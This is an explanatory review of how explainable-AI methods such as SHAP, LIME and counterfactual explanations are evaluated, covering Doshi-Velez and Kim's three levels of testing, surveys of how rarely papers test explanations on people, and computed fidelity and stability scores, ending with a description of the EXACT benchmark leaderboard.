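# How explanation methods for AI are evaluated, and what a realistic test bed would require

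## What explanation methods are for and the three ways of testing them

Explanation methods give people an account of how an artificial intelligence model works or why it gave a particular output. The field that develops them is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of the demand for these methods comes from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data and uses them to score new cases, for example by estimating how likely a borrower is to default or a patient is to fall ill. Many of these models combine so many variables in so many ways that nobody can follow the calculation. Others are simple enough to follow, but their owners keep them secret. People call both kinds "black boxes". Banks, hospitals and public agencies still have to decide whether to act on the scores, and explanations are supposed to help them decide. Whether explanations do help has to be tested, and the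 available tests differ greatly in cost and in what they can establish.

### Kinds of explanation

Some models need no separate explanation, because a person can read them. Rudin (2018) gives one in full in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. They are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that is widely used in the US justice system and takes in more than 130 factors.

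When nobody can read the model, the alternative is a post-hoc explanation, in which a second procedure probes the finished model and returns a simplified account of it. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. Rudin objects to this approach for high-stakes decisions. A simplified account cannot match the model everywhere, because an account that did would be equivalent to the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. It can also reproduce the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. A model might predict arrests from age and criminal history alone, but its explanation might cite race, because race is correlated with both.

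Rudin's remedy is to build readable models, and she calls it a myth that this sacrifices accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-structured variables. In *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) also prefer readable models where feasible. But they note that large language models and many other modern systems have no known readable form, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

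Feature attribution is the most popular kind of post-hoc explanation among the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed; 70.6% of them had used it. It gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Suppose a school district has a model that scores pupils from 0 to 100 for the risk of not graduating on time. The average score is 20, and one pupil scores 62. An attribution for that pupil might look like this (all the figures are invented):

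| Input | This pupil | Average pupil | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days absent | 28 | 8 | 1.25 | +25 |
| Courses failed | 3 | 1 | 7 | +14 |
| Changes of school | 2 | 0.4 | 5 | +8 |
| Reading test score | 70 | 60 | −0.5 | −5 |

The contributions add up to 42, the difference between this pupil's score and the average score. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, produces output of this form. If the model adds up weighted inputs and the inputs are independent of each other, SHAP calculates each contribution as in the table, by multiplying the input's weight by the difference between the pupil's value and the average.

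Most models are not so simple, and the effect of one input depends on which others are already known. SHAP deals with this by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each one makes. Lundberg and Lee use a toy sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, if fever comes first, it adds 5 and cough takes away 3. If cough comes first, it adds 5 and fever takes away 3. Each symptom averages +1, and the two add up to the score of 2. These averages are Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide winnings in a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive division has all three of these properties: the contributions sum to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input never gets a smaller number when the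 model changes to depend on it more. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so the software usually approximates the averages.

LIME is slightly older than SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes how it makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the real model f in the neighbourhood π of the case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a cap on the number of inputs. The output is a short list of weighted reasons, but unlike SHAP's weights, LIME's need not add up to the score. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and the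 absence of fatigue as a reason against it.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that most attribution methods do not measure causes, so the table above does not show that a pupil who attended more would be more likely to graduate. It explains the model's score relative to a chosen reference point, here the average pupil. The methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. An organisation that switches methods may well get a different list of top reasons for the same case, so it needs evidence for choosing one method over another.

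Counterfactual explanations state what would have had to differ for the result to change, rather than what each input contributed. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed them, gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. If the school district acted on scores of 50 and above, a counterfactual for the pupil would be that with 18 days absent instead of 28, the score would have been 49.5, just below the threshold. Several different changes would usually alter the result, and the smallest is not always the most helpful, since people cannot change some variables.

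### Who uses an explanation, and for what

Not every system needs explaining. People are content to let a machine sort mail by postal code, for example, as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) note in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They trace the need for explanation to incompleteness, meaning that the designers could not write down everything they wanted from the system, such as fairness or safety in every situation. Someone therefore has to examine the system's reasoning and judge it, though who does this and what they have to judge vary considerably. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) goes further and values an explanation only by how much it improves the expected performance of whoever makes the decision.

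In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) drew on more than a hundred projects to work out how government agencies could use explanations. Their running example is an early intervention system, which some police departments use to list the officers most at risk of an adverse incident, such as unjustified use of force, in the next 12 months. The department can then offer those officers counselling, training or a change of duties. The system's model uses data from dispatches, arrests, traffic stops, citizens' reports and personnel records. The list includes only as many officers as the department can help at once.

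Developers use explanations for *debugging*. For example, a model might be trained on incidents that a department judged justified or unjustified long after they happened. If the training data include the later case status, the model learns from information it will not have when it makes real predictions. An explanation that ranks "case status" among the top inputs would expose the mistake.

*Trust and adoption.* A senior officer has to decide whether the department should use the model, and wants to know what generally raises or lowers a score. The officer can assess an explanation such as "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years", but not "positive first principal component of arrest data", which is a statistical composite of many variables.

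*Whether to intervene.* Internal affairs staff receive the list and must accept or overrule each name on it. Amarasinghe and colleagues show why this matters using lead inspections of homes. If 5% of all homes have a lead hazard and 30% of the homes a model picks have one, the model is far better than random inspection but still wrong on 70% of its picks. An explanation would be useful if it helped inspectors spot the wrong picks.

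An explanation can help staff decide how to intervene. For example, it might show that a police officer's score rests mainly on recent dispatches. Staff look into the record, find a run of high-stress calls, and move the officer to quieter work for a while. Because the explanation is not truly causal, they rely on their knowledge of policing to get from a top-ranked input to a remedy.

*Recourse.* The flagged officer may want to dispute an error in the data or lower the score. Wachter and colleagues set similar aims for counterfactuals, which should let the affected person understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change. The suggested changes must be ones the person can make, such as reducing debt rather than being ten years younger.

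The same attribution list could let a developer find a data error in a minute but give the flagged officer nothing to act on. A test of "explanation quality" in general is therefore hard to interpret until somebody says which user and decision it is meant to represent.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests into three levels, and researchers still use their terms.

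In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task or part of it. In the police example, internal affairs staff would review real lists with and without explanations, and the researchers would count how often the staff picked the right officers. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the benefit with how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task, which is a demanding standard. This is the most expensive level of evaluation because experts' time costs money, few experts are available, and the experiment needs careful design. But it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose, so Doshi-Velez and Kim regard success as strong evidence.

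Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part, which makes the pool of participants larger and the study cheaper. Researchers often pay crowd workers per task through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level best for general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people grasp under severe time pressure. For such questions, an artificial task lets the experimenter hold everything else constant.

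Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for quality instead of testing explanations with people, so it needs no approval from an ethics board. The formula might measure how few inputs an explanation mentions, or its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this approach most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model or measure in question. They also accepted it for methods that are not yet mature, and where experiments on people would be unethical.

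So they considered the simpler levels of testing equally sound science, provided that the levels inform each other. Real tasks should shape the simplified ones, and methods that score well on a formula should also work well in use. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task in the cells. Patterns in the table would suggest what makes tasks alike in their need for explanation, such as time pressure or the user's expertise, and simpler experiments could then test those ideas. They admitted that filling in the table would take a lot of resources, since every cell requires a real application. In the meantime, they asked that a paper's claim match its test. A paper about a better algorithm for sparse models can rely on computed scores, but a paper that promises help in a particular application should show it there, or at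 least on a closely related task with human participants.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends starting with automated tests as a foundation for the other levels, because new methods keep appearing and automated tests can compare them quickly at scale. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that researchers mostly rely on these tests without checking them. They say that work at each level has become isolated from the others, and that people optimise fidelity and similar measures without asking whether higher scores go with any benefit to users. They would keep the automated measures but treat each one as a hypothesis to be tested, task by task, against what people achieve.

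### The critique

Amarasinghe and colleagues make this complaint most pointedly. They argue that researchers develop most explanation methods as general-purpose tools with a loose aim such as transparency, not for a particular user making a particular decision. Researchers then test the methods on benchmark datasets, which are public and reused across many papers, such as the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They measure success with general metrics like AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones across the whole range of scores. When the tests involve people at all, those people are often Mechanical Turk workers.

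Each of these choices leaves out something that may affect whether an explanation is useful. Agencies' data come from several sources, such as jail bookings and ambulance calls, and the patterns in them shift over time. A mental health team that can reach 200 people needs the top 200 names to be right and cares little about how the other thousands are ranked. An expert has knowledge that a crowd worker lacks, which could make the explanation more useful or make it redundant. Good results from a test with the wrong data, metric and participants are therefore weak evidence that a method will work well in the agency.

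The papers that introduced the two best-known attribution methods fit the description. Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP on MNIST digits and on groups of 30 and 52 Mechanical Turk participants, who divided up the credit in short invented stories. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on product reviews and newsgroup posts, using simulated users, Mechanical Turk workers and graduate students. Their experiments tested LIME on the tasks those people were given, which included picking the better of two text classifiers. The paper's opening illustration is of a doctor who uses a list of flu symptoms to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, but no doctors took part in the experiments, which did not test that use.

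Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that nobody knows whether explanation methods work in practice, so an agency choosing among SHAP, LIME and no explanation has no sound basis for the choice. They do not claim that the methods fail, and they accept that benchmarks have been crucial for developing and refining them. They found few studies with real tasks, real data and real users, and each of those lacked at least one thing a conclusive test would need. Amarasinghe (2022) repeated this criticism in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, which reported a new experiment on fraud detection. Moshkovitz and colleagues were still making a similar criticism in 2026, writing that explanations "are often generated and discarded without guiding meaningful action".

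## How often explanations are tested on people, and why so rarely on real users

Several teams have counted what share of papers on explainable AI include a test with people, with results from under 1% to 22%. Much of the spread comes from differences in which kinds of papers they counted and how they looked for human tests. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole field through a search of a general database. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers papers from twelve major computer science conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues covered three machine learning conferences in a later period, and *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviews work on computer security.

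| Review | Papers counted | How the reviewers read them | Share with a human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints from about a decade | Keyword search, then by hand for 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers on explainability, 2023–2024 | With a language model | 11% |
| Nadeem and colleagues | 75 security studies, mostly since 2014 | By hand | 14% |
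| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduce an explanation method, 2014–2020 | By hand | 22% |

### What the counts include and miss

Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory spent three months refining two searches of Scopus, a database of research literature, with a librarian's help. The broad search looked in titles and abstracts for terms such as "explainable AI", "interpretable machine learning" and "XAI", and returned 18,254 papers. The narrow search also required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", and returned 253. Three readers scored each of these 253 papers. They set 16 aside as off topic, found a human experiment in 128 and found none in the other 109. The 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254. Suh recalled in an article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the team had expected 30% or 40%. That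 article gives the number of papers with a human experiment as 126.

The team calculated the 0.7% by counting the other 18,001 papers, which it did not read, as having no tests on people. At least one of them almost certainly had one. The narrow search does not pick up "user study", a common name for such a test, or "participants", "crowd workers" or "questionnaire". A paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 40 doctors" would count as having no human test, as would one that described its experiment only in the main text.

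Other reviews suggest that the search missed many papers. In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers on explainable AI with user studies, nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found. The percentages from Nauta and Moshkovitz imply about 69 and 68 such papers, which together exceed 128 even though they come from separate years and only a few conferences. Some of these papers may also lie outside the broad search, so there is no simple way to correct the 0.7%. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%. Their main point still holds, but 0.7% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate.

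The broad search may also include papers that did not need a human test. Suh and colleagues give the example of scientific work that uses explanations to discover how a system works, where specialists can check the discovery directly. They believe such papers are a small minority but did not count them. They also left out reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English.

Reading every paper avoids the keyword problem but limits how many papers a review can cover. Nauta and colleagues searched conference titles for variants of "explain" and "interpret", found 606 papers, and kept the 312 that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 58% included some quantitative test of the explanations, while a third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. The reviewers did not read appendices, so they may have missed some user studies reported there.

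Moshkovitz and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model, and only 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With 20 different questions, perhaps one or two of those 25 answers concerned user studies, so the check is weak evidence that the 11% figure is accurate. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

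Nadeem and colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies and chose 75 as representative of the different problem areas, so their 14% does not come from a random sample. But one would expect more testing in security, since 58% of the 75 studies offered help to people such as malware analysts. The user studies had a median of eight participants.

Counterfactual explanations have some of the higher reported rates of testing on people. Keane and colleagues found in 2021 that 21% of counterfactual approaches had been tested in experiments with people, according to *The explanation dialogues* (2025). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) cites a survey in which 36 of 127 works, or 28%, used human evaluation. Some similar-looking percentages measure something else. For example, Nauta and colleagues cite a 2018 review in which 5% of papers evaluated their method and quantified its relevance,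 a definition that does not mention people.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reviewed research on recommendation systems, which suggest items such as products or films and often explain their suggestions. It distinguished tests of correctness, which check whether a system matches the researchers' specifications, from tests of effectiveness, which check whether it works as intended in the real world. It found five evaluation approaches: case studies, comparative evaluations, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations. The papers strongly favoured testing correctness, though CSET cautioned that other research areas might differ. Petraitytė and Slotkienė (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Data-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about research published between 2021 and 2026. They found that system-oriented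 metrics still dominated and that direct evaluation with people was underrepresented.

### From any people to experts at work

Tests on people can be minimal. Some of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted asked participants little more than whether they thought something was explainable, or had them compare the new explanation with an obviously worse one with grammatical or logical errors. Many used college students, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

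Domain experts appear much less often. Nauta and colleagues found them in 23% of the user studies, or about 16 of the 312 papers (5%). This is the clearest figure available for the share of new methods that researchers tried on experts. More precise counts are difficult because many papers do not describe their participants. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) surveys 121 user studies and classifies participants by their knowledge of AI and of the subject area, with a separate category for studies that did not report this knowledge.

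In medicine, Mohamed and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of explainable AI for cancer and found that 83% excluded clinicians, according to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*. The other 17% involved clinicians in some way, but that can mean advising on the design. Amarasinghe, who reported the fraud detection experiment, similarly notes that many studies with data scientists, child welfare workers and healthcare professionals explore what users need without measuring whether an explanation helps.

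None of these reviews gives a separate share for domain experts doing their real task. Nauta and colleagues count all tests with domain experts as "application-grounded" evaluation, with no separate category for experts working on a simplified exercise, so the 5% is probably an upper limit on that share. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 clinical studies and reported an absence of research on fidelity, clinicians' trust or usability in real-world settings. Pičulin and colleagues reviewed a much larger set of papers, all with user studies, and judged most of those studies to be far removed from real users and applications.

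### Whether every new method needs a user study

A low share is a problem only if the papers should have included a user study. Suh and colleagues think papers should include one whenever explainability is a central claim. They compare the field to a drug company, which would not sell a new drug without clinical trials, however convincing its simulations and tests on mice were. The comparison is persuasive for a tool that doctors are about to use, but less so for the first paper on a new method, because drug researchers also publish laboratory results long before any patient takes the drug.

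Some researchers also argue against testing on people too early. Nauta and colleagues cite Greenberg and Buxton, who warned that user studies early in design can kill creative ideas or promote poor ones. They also cite Miller, who accepts proxy measures for methods in early development, as do Doshi-Velez and Kim. Moshkovitz and colleagues direct their criticism mainly at methods that claim to help somebody, and exempt research that studies a model's internals for scientific understanding.

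A paper that makes no such claim, or a modest one, can reasonably leave the user study to somebody else. It matters more whether anyone ever does the study. Nauta and colleagues set aside 49 papers that applied or evaluated explanation methods without introducing one, and the number of such papers rose in 2019 and again in 2020. Suh and colleagues wonder whether a paper should get credit for building on other work that includes human evidence. But these reviews count papers and do not track whether each method was eventually tested in later work. Their totals also give a method used by thousands of people the same weight as one that nobody adopted.

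It is also hard to tell whether the share is changing. Nauta and colleagues found that it stayed at around 20% from 2016 to 2020, while purely anecdotal evaluation became less common and quantitative evaluation slightly more so. The number of user studies grew because the field did. The lower figure of 11% for 2023 and 2024 may not reflect a real fall, because the two reviews covered different conferences and kinds of papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted all papers mainly about explainability, and 19% of theirs concerned mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks and is often not intended for lay users. The figures do not show that human testing has become more common, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still describes automatic experiments as dominating the literature.

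### Why researchers rarely test on real users

None of the four reviews in the table involved asking researchers why they had not run a user study, so any account of the causes is partly guesswork.

The expense of experts' time is the reason with the most direct evidence. Nadeem and colleagues write that "analyst time is expensive", and that many security papers measure fidelity or efficiency instead. Others replace the user study with the researchers' own qualitative analysis, which risks selecting only the successful explanations. In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), researchers who had run tests on real-world uses describe them as time-consuming. Several of the papers Suh and colleagues read had only two or three experts. Amarasinghe's experiment had three fraud analysts, too few to assign different people to different explanations, so the team randomised the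 transactions instead. This evidence documents the burden on researchers who tried to run such studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that the burden deterred everyone else, which is plausible, but they offer this only "anecdotally".

Many papers never specify who the explanation is for. Nadeem and colleagues could not find an intended user in 17 of the 75 security studies, and another six assumed that the model's designer was also its user. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a formal definition of what the explanation should achieve in only 11% of papers. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* cites a review in which 97% of works said that explanations serve users, though most of those works included no user study. Suh and colleagues often met the view that a method is intuitively clear because it is concise or uses natural language, or that it needs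 no test because it is explainable by design. A researcher who has not decided whether an explanation is for a malware analyst or a phone owner cannot recruit either, so the link between unspecified users and missing user studies is fairly secure.

User studies may also be rare because some people don't know how to evaluate explanations. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only four people (11.8%) had run a user study in the project they described. The most common check was comparison with expert knowledge, which 44.1% had used.

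The evidence on confidentiality is thinner. Amarasinghe's team withheld the name of the online merchant whose transactions they used so that they could discuss the results in detail. This shows that a partner's interests can limit what researchers publish, but it does not show how many studies never start because an organisation refuses to share its data. Confidentiality also affects the counts, because a bank or software company may test explanations on its own staff and never publish the results, and a literature review would miss that test. CSET looked at research papers partly because information about how AI developers evaluate their systems is not always public.

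Short conference cycles may explain why user studies are rare, but this is conjecture. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention that user studies are slower, and a machine learning researcher with a few months before the next deadline can run another benchmark more easily than recruit twenty nurses. But conferences on human-computer interaction have deadlines too, and user studies are more common there. The difference may be due more to training and to what each community expects of a paper.

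Another suggested cause is that reviewers expect comparisons on shared datasets and give little credit for work with people. Pičulin and colleagues call for the AI community to appreciate good user studies more, and Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat evaluation design as a real contribution. Both recommendations imply that reviewers currently undervalue this work. The literature counts and the survey did not cover what reviewers wrote, but some conferences publish their reviews, so somebody could check.

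When researchers do test explanations on people, they often choose those who are easiest to reach. Amarasinghe lists crowd workers and people in academic settings as common stand-ins for experts. An obvious reason is that they are easier to recruit. Easier ethics approval is a less certain reason, because studies with crowd workers can need approval too. An ethics board at Harvard reviewed Moshkovitz and colleagues' questionnaire for 34 professionals.

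When Suh and colleagues presented their results, researchers from medicine and from privacy and security told them that their own fields had the same problem. A researcher in disability studies described developers who test tools on blindfolded sighted people instead of blind people. If these accounts are right, part of the cause is that substitutes are easier to recruit than real users, and better explanation methods would not change that.

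### The case for cheap tests

One argument for the present practice is that realistic tests require access that many researchers lack. Amarasinghe's experiment needed a merchant with 231,362 past transactions, a deployed fraud model and professional analysts, and several of the researchers worked for the fraud detection company Feedzai. A doctoral student without such contacts could not have run it, but can download a public dataset and compare a new method with older ones the same week. If every paper required domain experts, fewer people could propose methods, mostly those at institutions with industrial or clinical partners.

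Computed tests are also easier to repeat, because anyone with the code and data can rerun them. Critics cited by Nauta and colleagues complain that results from user studies are rarely replicable or even comparable. Pičulin and colleagues, who want more and better user studies, also found that most existing ones lack reproducibility, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. A study with such flaws may be no more informative than a benchmark, even though it costs more.

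Scale is another obstacle to testing explanations on people. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many for any team to show to people. The problem is greater for researchers who build AI agents to automate interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes human judgement as a bottleneck that makes manual evaluation impractical for such work. It reports an alternative test, which checked whether an agent could reproduce explanations from six published studies by human researchers. This test still relies on human work, but researchers can reuse that work in every later test.

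Automated tests can also catch errors that people would miss. Nauta and colleagues describe a check in which researchers randomise a model's internal parameters and generate the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced the check, showed that some maps of the image regions that supposedly mattered to a model look very similar to the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted may well be convinced that it explains the answer "bird". User studies can also favour simple explanations that match what people expect, and so give low scores to a method that accurately shows a model's strange reasoning.

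Suh and colleagues respond to the worry about bias by noting that researchers already use benchmark datasets that carry human biases. A more serious objection is that an explanation can pass the test of changing with the model's parameters and still be wrong, and even a correct explanation may be of no use to the person reading it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) rejects evaluating healthcare explanations against a dataset of correct answers, because success depends on the user and the context as well as on the model and the explanation.

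Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 35.3% of their respondents used quantitative measures, and concluded that practitioners ignore these measures because nobody has shown that they matter in real work. The survey does not establish that reason, and some respondents may not have known which measures to use. A well-designed measure is still useful for screening, because a low score can be enough to discard a method before experts spend time on it.

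## Computed scores on benchmark datasets

Researchers can score an explanation without involving users by comparing it with the model's behaviour, usually on cases from a public benchmark dataset. They can also create artificial data for which the right explanation is known and check whether the explanation being tested matches it.

### How the scores work

LIME's fidelity depends on how closely its simple model g agrees with the real model f near the case in question. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) gives the usual measure of their disagreement:

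L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z of the original case x. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, and σ sets how quickly. A lower L means higher fidelity. If g is 5 points off on a copy with a weight of 0.5, that copy adds 0.5 × 5² = 12.5 to L. An error of 20 points on a distant copy with a weight of 0.01 adds only 4. The result depends on which copies the method makes. According to *GLIME* (2023), LIME's copies tend to lie far from the original, so the simple model can be inaccurate near the original.

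For a ranked list of inputs, the most popular tests are deletion and insertion, which *RISE* (2018) proposed for images and *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) studied for models that predict a quantity. Deletion replaces the inputs one at a time with a neutral value, called a baseline, starting with the input that the explanation ranks highest. After each step, the researcher records the model's output. If the ranking is right, the output drops quickly and the area under the curve is small:

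Deletion = Σ f(x with its top i inputs replaced), for i = 1 to the number of inputs

Insertion starts from the baseline and restores the real values in the same order, so a large area is good.

The pupil from the earlier attribution table shows how this works. The model gave the pupil a risk score of 62, against an average of 20. Absences contributed +25, failed courses +14, changes of school +8 and reading −5. With the average pupil as the baseline, a correct ranking and a poor one score as follows:

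| Ranking | Score after each deletion | Sum | Score after each insertion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absences, courses, schools, reading | 37, 23, 15, 20 | 95 | 45, 59, 67, 62 | 233 |
| Schools, reading, courses, absences | 54, 59, 45, 20 | 178 | 28, 23, 37, 62 | 150 |

The correct ranking wins on both tests. Neither test checks the size of the contributions, only their order. Infidelity does check the size. It changes the inputs by random amounts I, uses the attributions φ to predict the change in the output, and averages the squared error:

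Infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

If an explanation implies that ten fewer absences would lower a score by 12.5 points, but the score falls by only 8, the squared error is 4.5², or 20.25. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the Faithfulness Estimate, which also alters inputs and compares the changes in the prediction with the attributions, but reports the match on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers use "fidelity", "faithfulness" and "correctness" roughly interchangeably for all these scores.

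Stability is a different property. It measures whether similar cases get similar explanations, often by the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the case:

Instability = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over cases x′ close to x

A method that gave every pupil the same list would get a perfect stability score of zero. Stability can also conflict with fidelity, because if the model's output differs sharply between two similar pupils, an accurate explanation may have to differ sharply too. Some methods are unstable even for a single pupil. LIME makes its copies at random, so two runs on the same pupil can produce different lists.

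### Why the scores disagree

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a deletion test has to replace it with a baseline value. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tried 11 baselines, including noise, a single colour and shuffled patches of the image, on 14,000 explanations of an image classifier. The ranking of attribution methods by deletion changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could choose a baseline that favours a particular method.

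The problem arises even when the model only adds up weighted inputs. Picard and colleagues show that with a baseline of zero, the best ranking orders inputs by weight multiplied by value. If the baseline adds random noise instead, only the weights matter. For the pupil, a zero baseline ranks 28 absences at 1.25 points each above three failed courses at 7 points each, and a noise baseline reverses that order.

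Insertion gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of its score came from images unlike those the model had learned from. It starts with an image that contains only the baseline, and a model's response to such an image may be weak evidence of how it handles photographs. None of the existing baselines that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the image natural. Filling the gap with realistic scenery does not solve this, because a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them can still do so if a program replaces that snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose a baseline computed separately for each model, which does better on both counts but is perfect on neither.

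The choice between deletion and insertion can also decide which method scores best. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that sharply focused maps do well on deletion and more spread-out maps do well on insertion. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) averaged scores over only 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that RISE had the best insertion score while ε-LRP had the best deletion score.

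Some disagreements arise because the scores test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two scores for an explanation that selects a set of inputs R:

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R), where lower is better

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(everything except R), where higher is better

A hypothetical model gives a home a 90% chance of a lead hazard if it was built before 1950 or has a past paint violation, and 10% otherwise. One home meets both conditions, and the explanation cites only its age. Age alone still produces 90%, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible score. Without age, the paint violation still produces 90%, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible score here. Both scores are correct because the home's age is enough for the prediction but not necessary for it. Shanklin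 and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that evaluators must justify their choice of score by the explanation's purpose.

The scores also disagree in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanation methods for models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between one faithfulness score and several others, but no correlation between the infidelity score and the rest. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one score often ranked lowest on another. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) warns that studies relying on one or a few scores risk selection bias.

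A score can also share assumptions with the methods it is used to evaluate. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared four methods on databases of linked tables. Three of them removed columns in the same way as the fidelity test, and their scores were closely matched. The fourth removed columns differently when computing its explanations, and its scores were quite different. Part of that gap may reflect the shared removal procedure rather than the quality of the explanations.

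### Planted answers and the EXACT leaderboard

With artificial data, researchers know which inputs carry the signal and can compare an explanation with those inputs directly. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype of an online platform for such tests, developed partly at Germany's national metrology institute. Its main datasets are 64 × 64 pixel images with Tetris pieces hidden in a noisy background. In the simplest version, the model has to tell a T-shaped piece from an L-shaped one, and the right explanation highlights the places where the pieces can appear. The 12 versions combine four ways of setting the problem with three kinds of background. A more realistic dataset adds artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults, and the model has to tell round lesions from irregular ones.

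A researcher downloads the training data and a ready-made model, puts the code for an explanation method into a template and uploads it. The platform runs the code on private test images and adds the results to a leaderboard alongside those of popular methods. The leaderboard has three scores, each with a maximum of 1. In the formulas, s is the importance that the explanation gives to each pixel, and F is the set of k pixels that carry the signal.

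| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | (number of the top k pixels that are in F) / k | Whether the highest-ranked pixels are the right ones |
| Earth mover's distance | 1 − OT(s, F) / δ | How far the importance would have to move to match F |
| Importance mass accuracy | (sum of s over F) / (sum of s over all pixels) | The share of all importance that falls on the right pixels |

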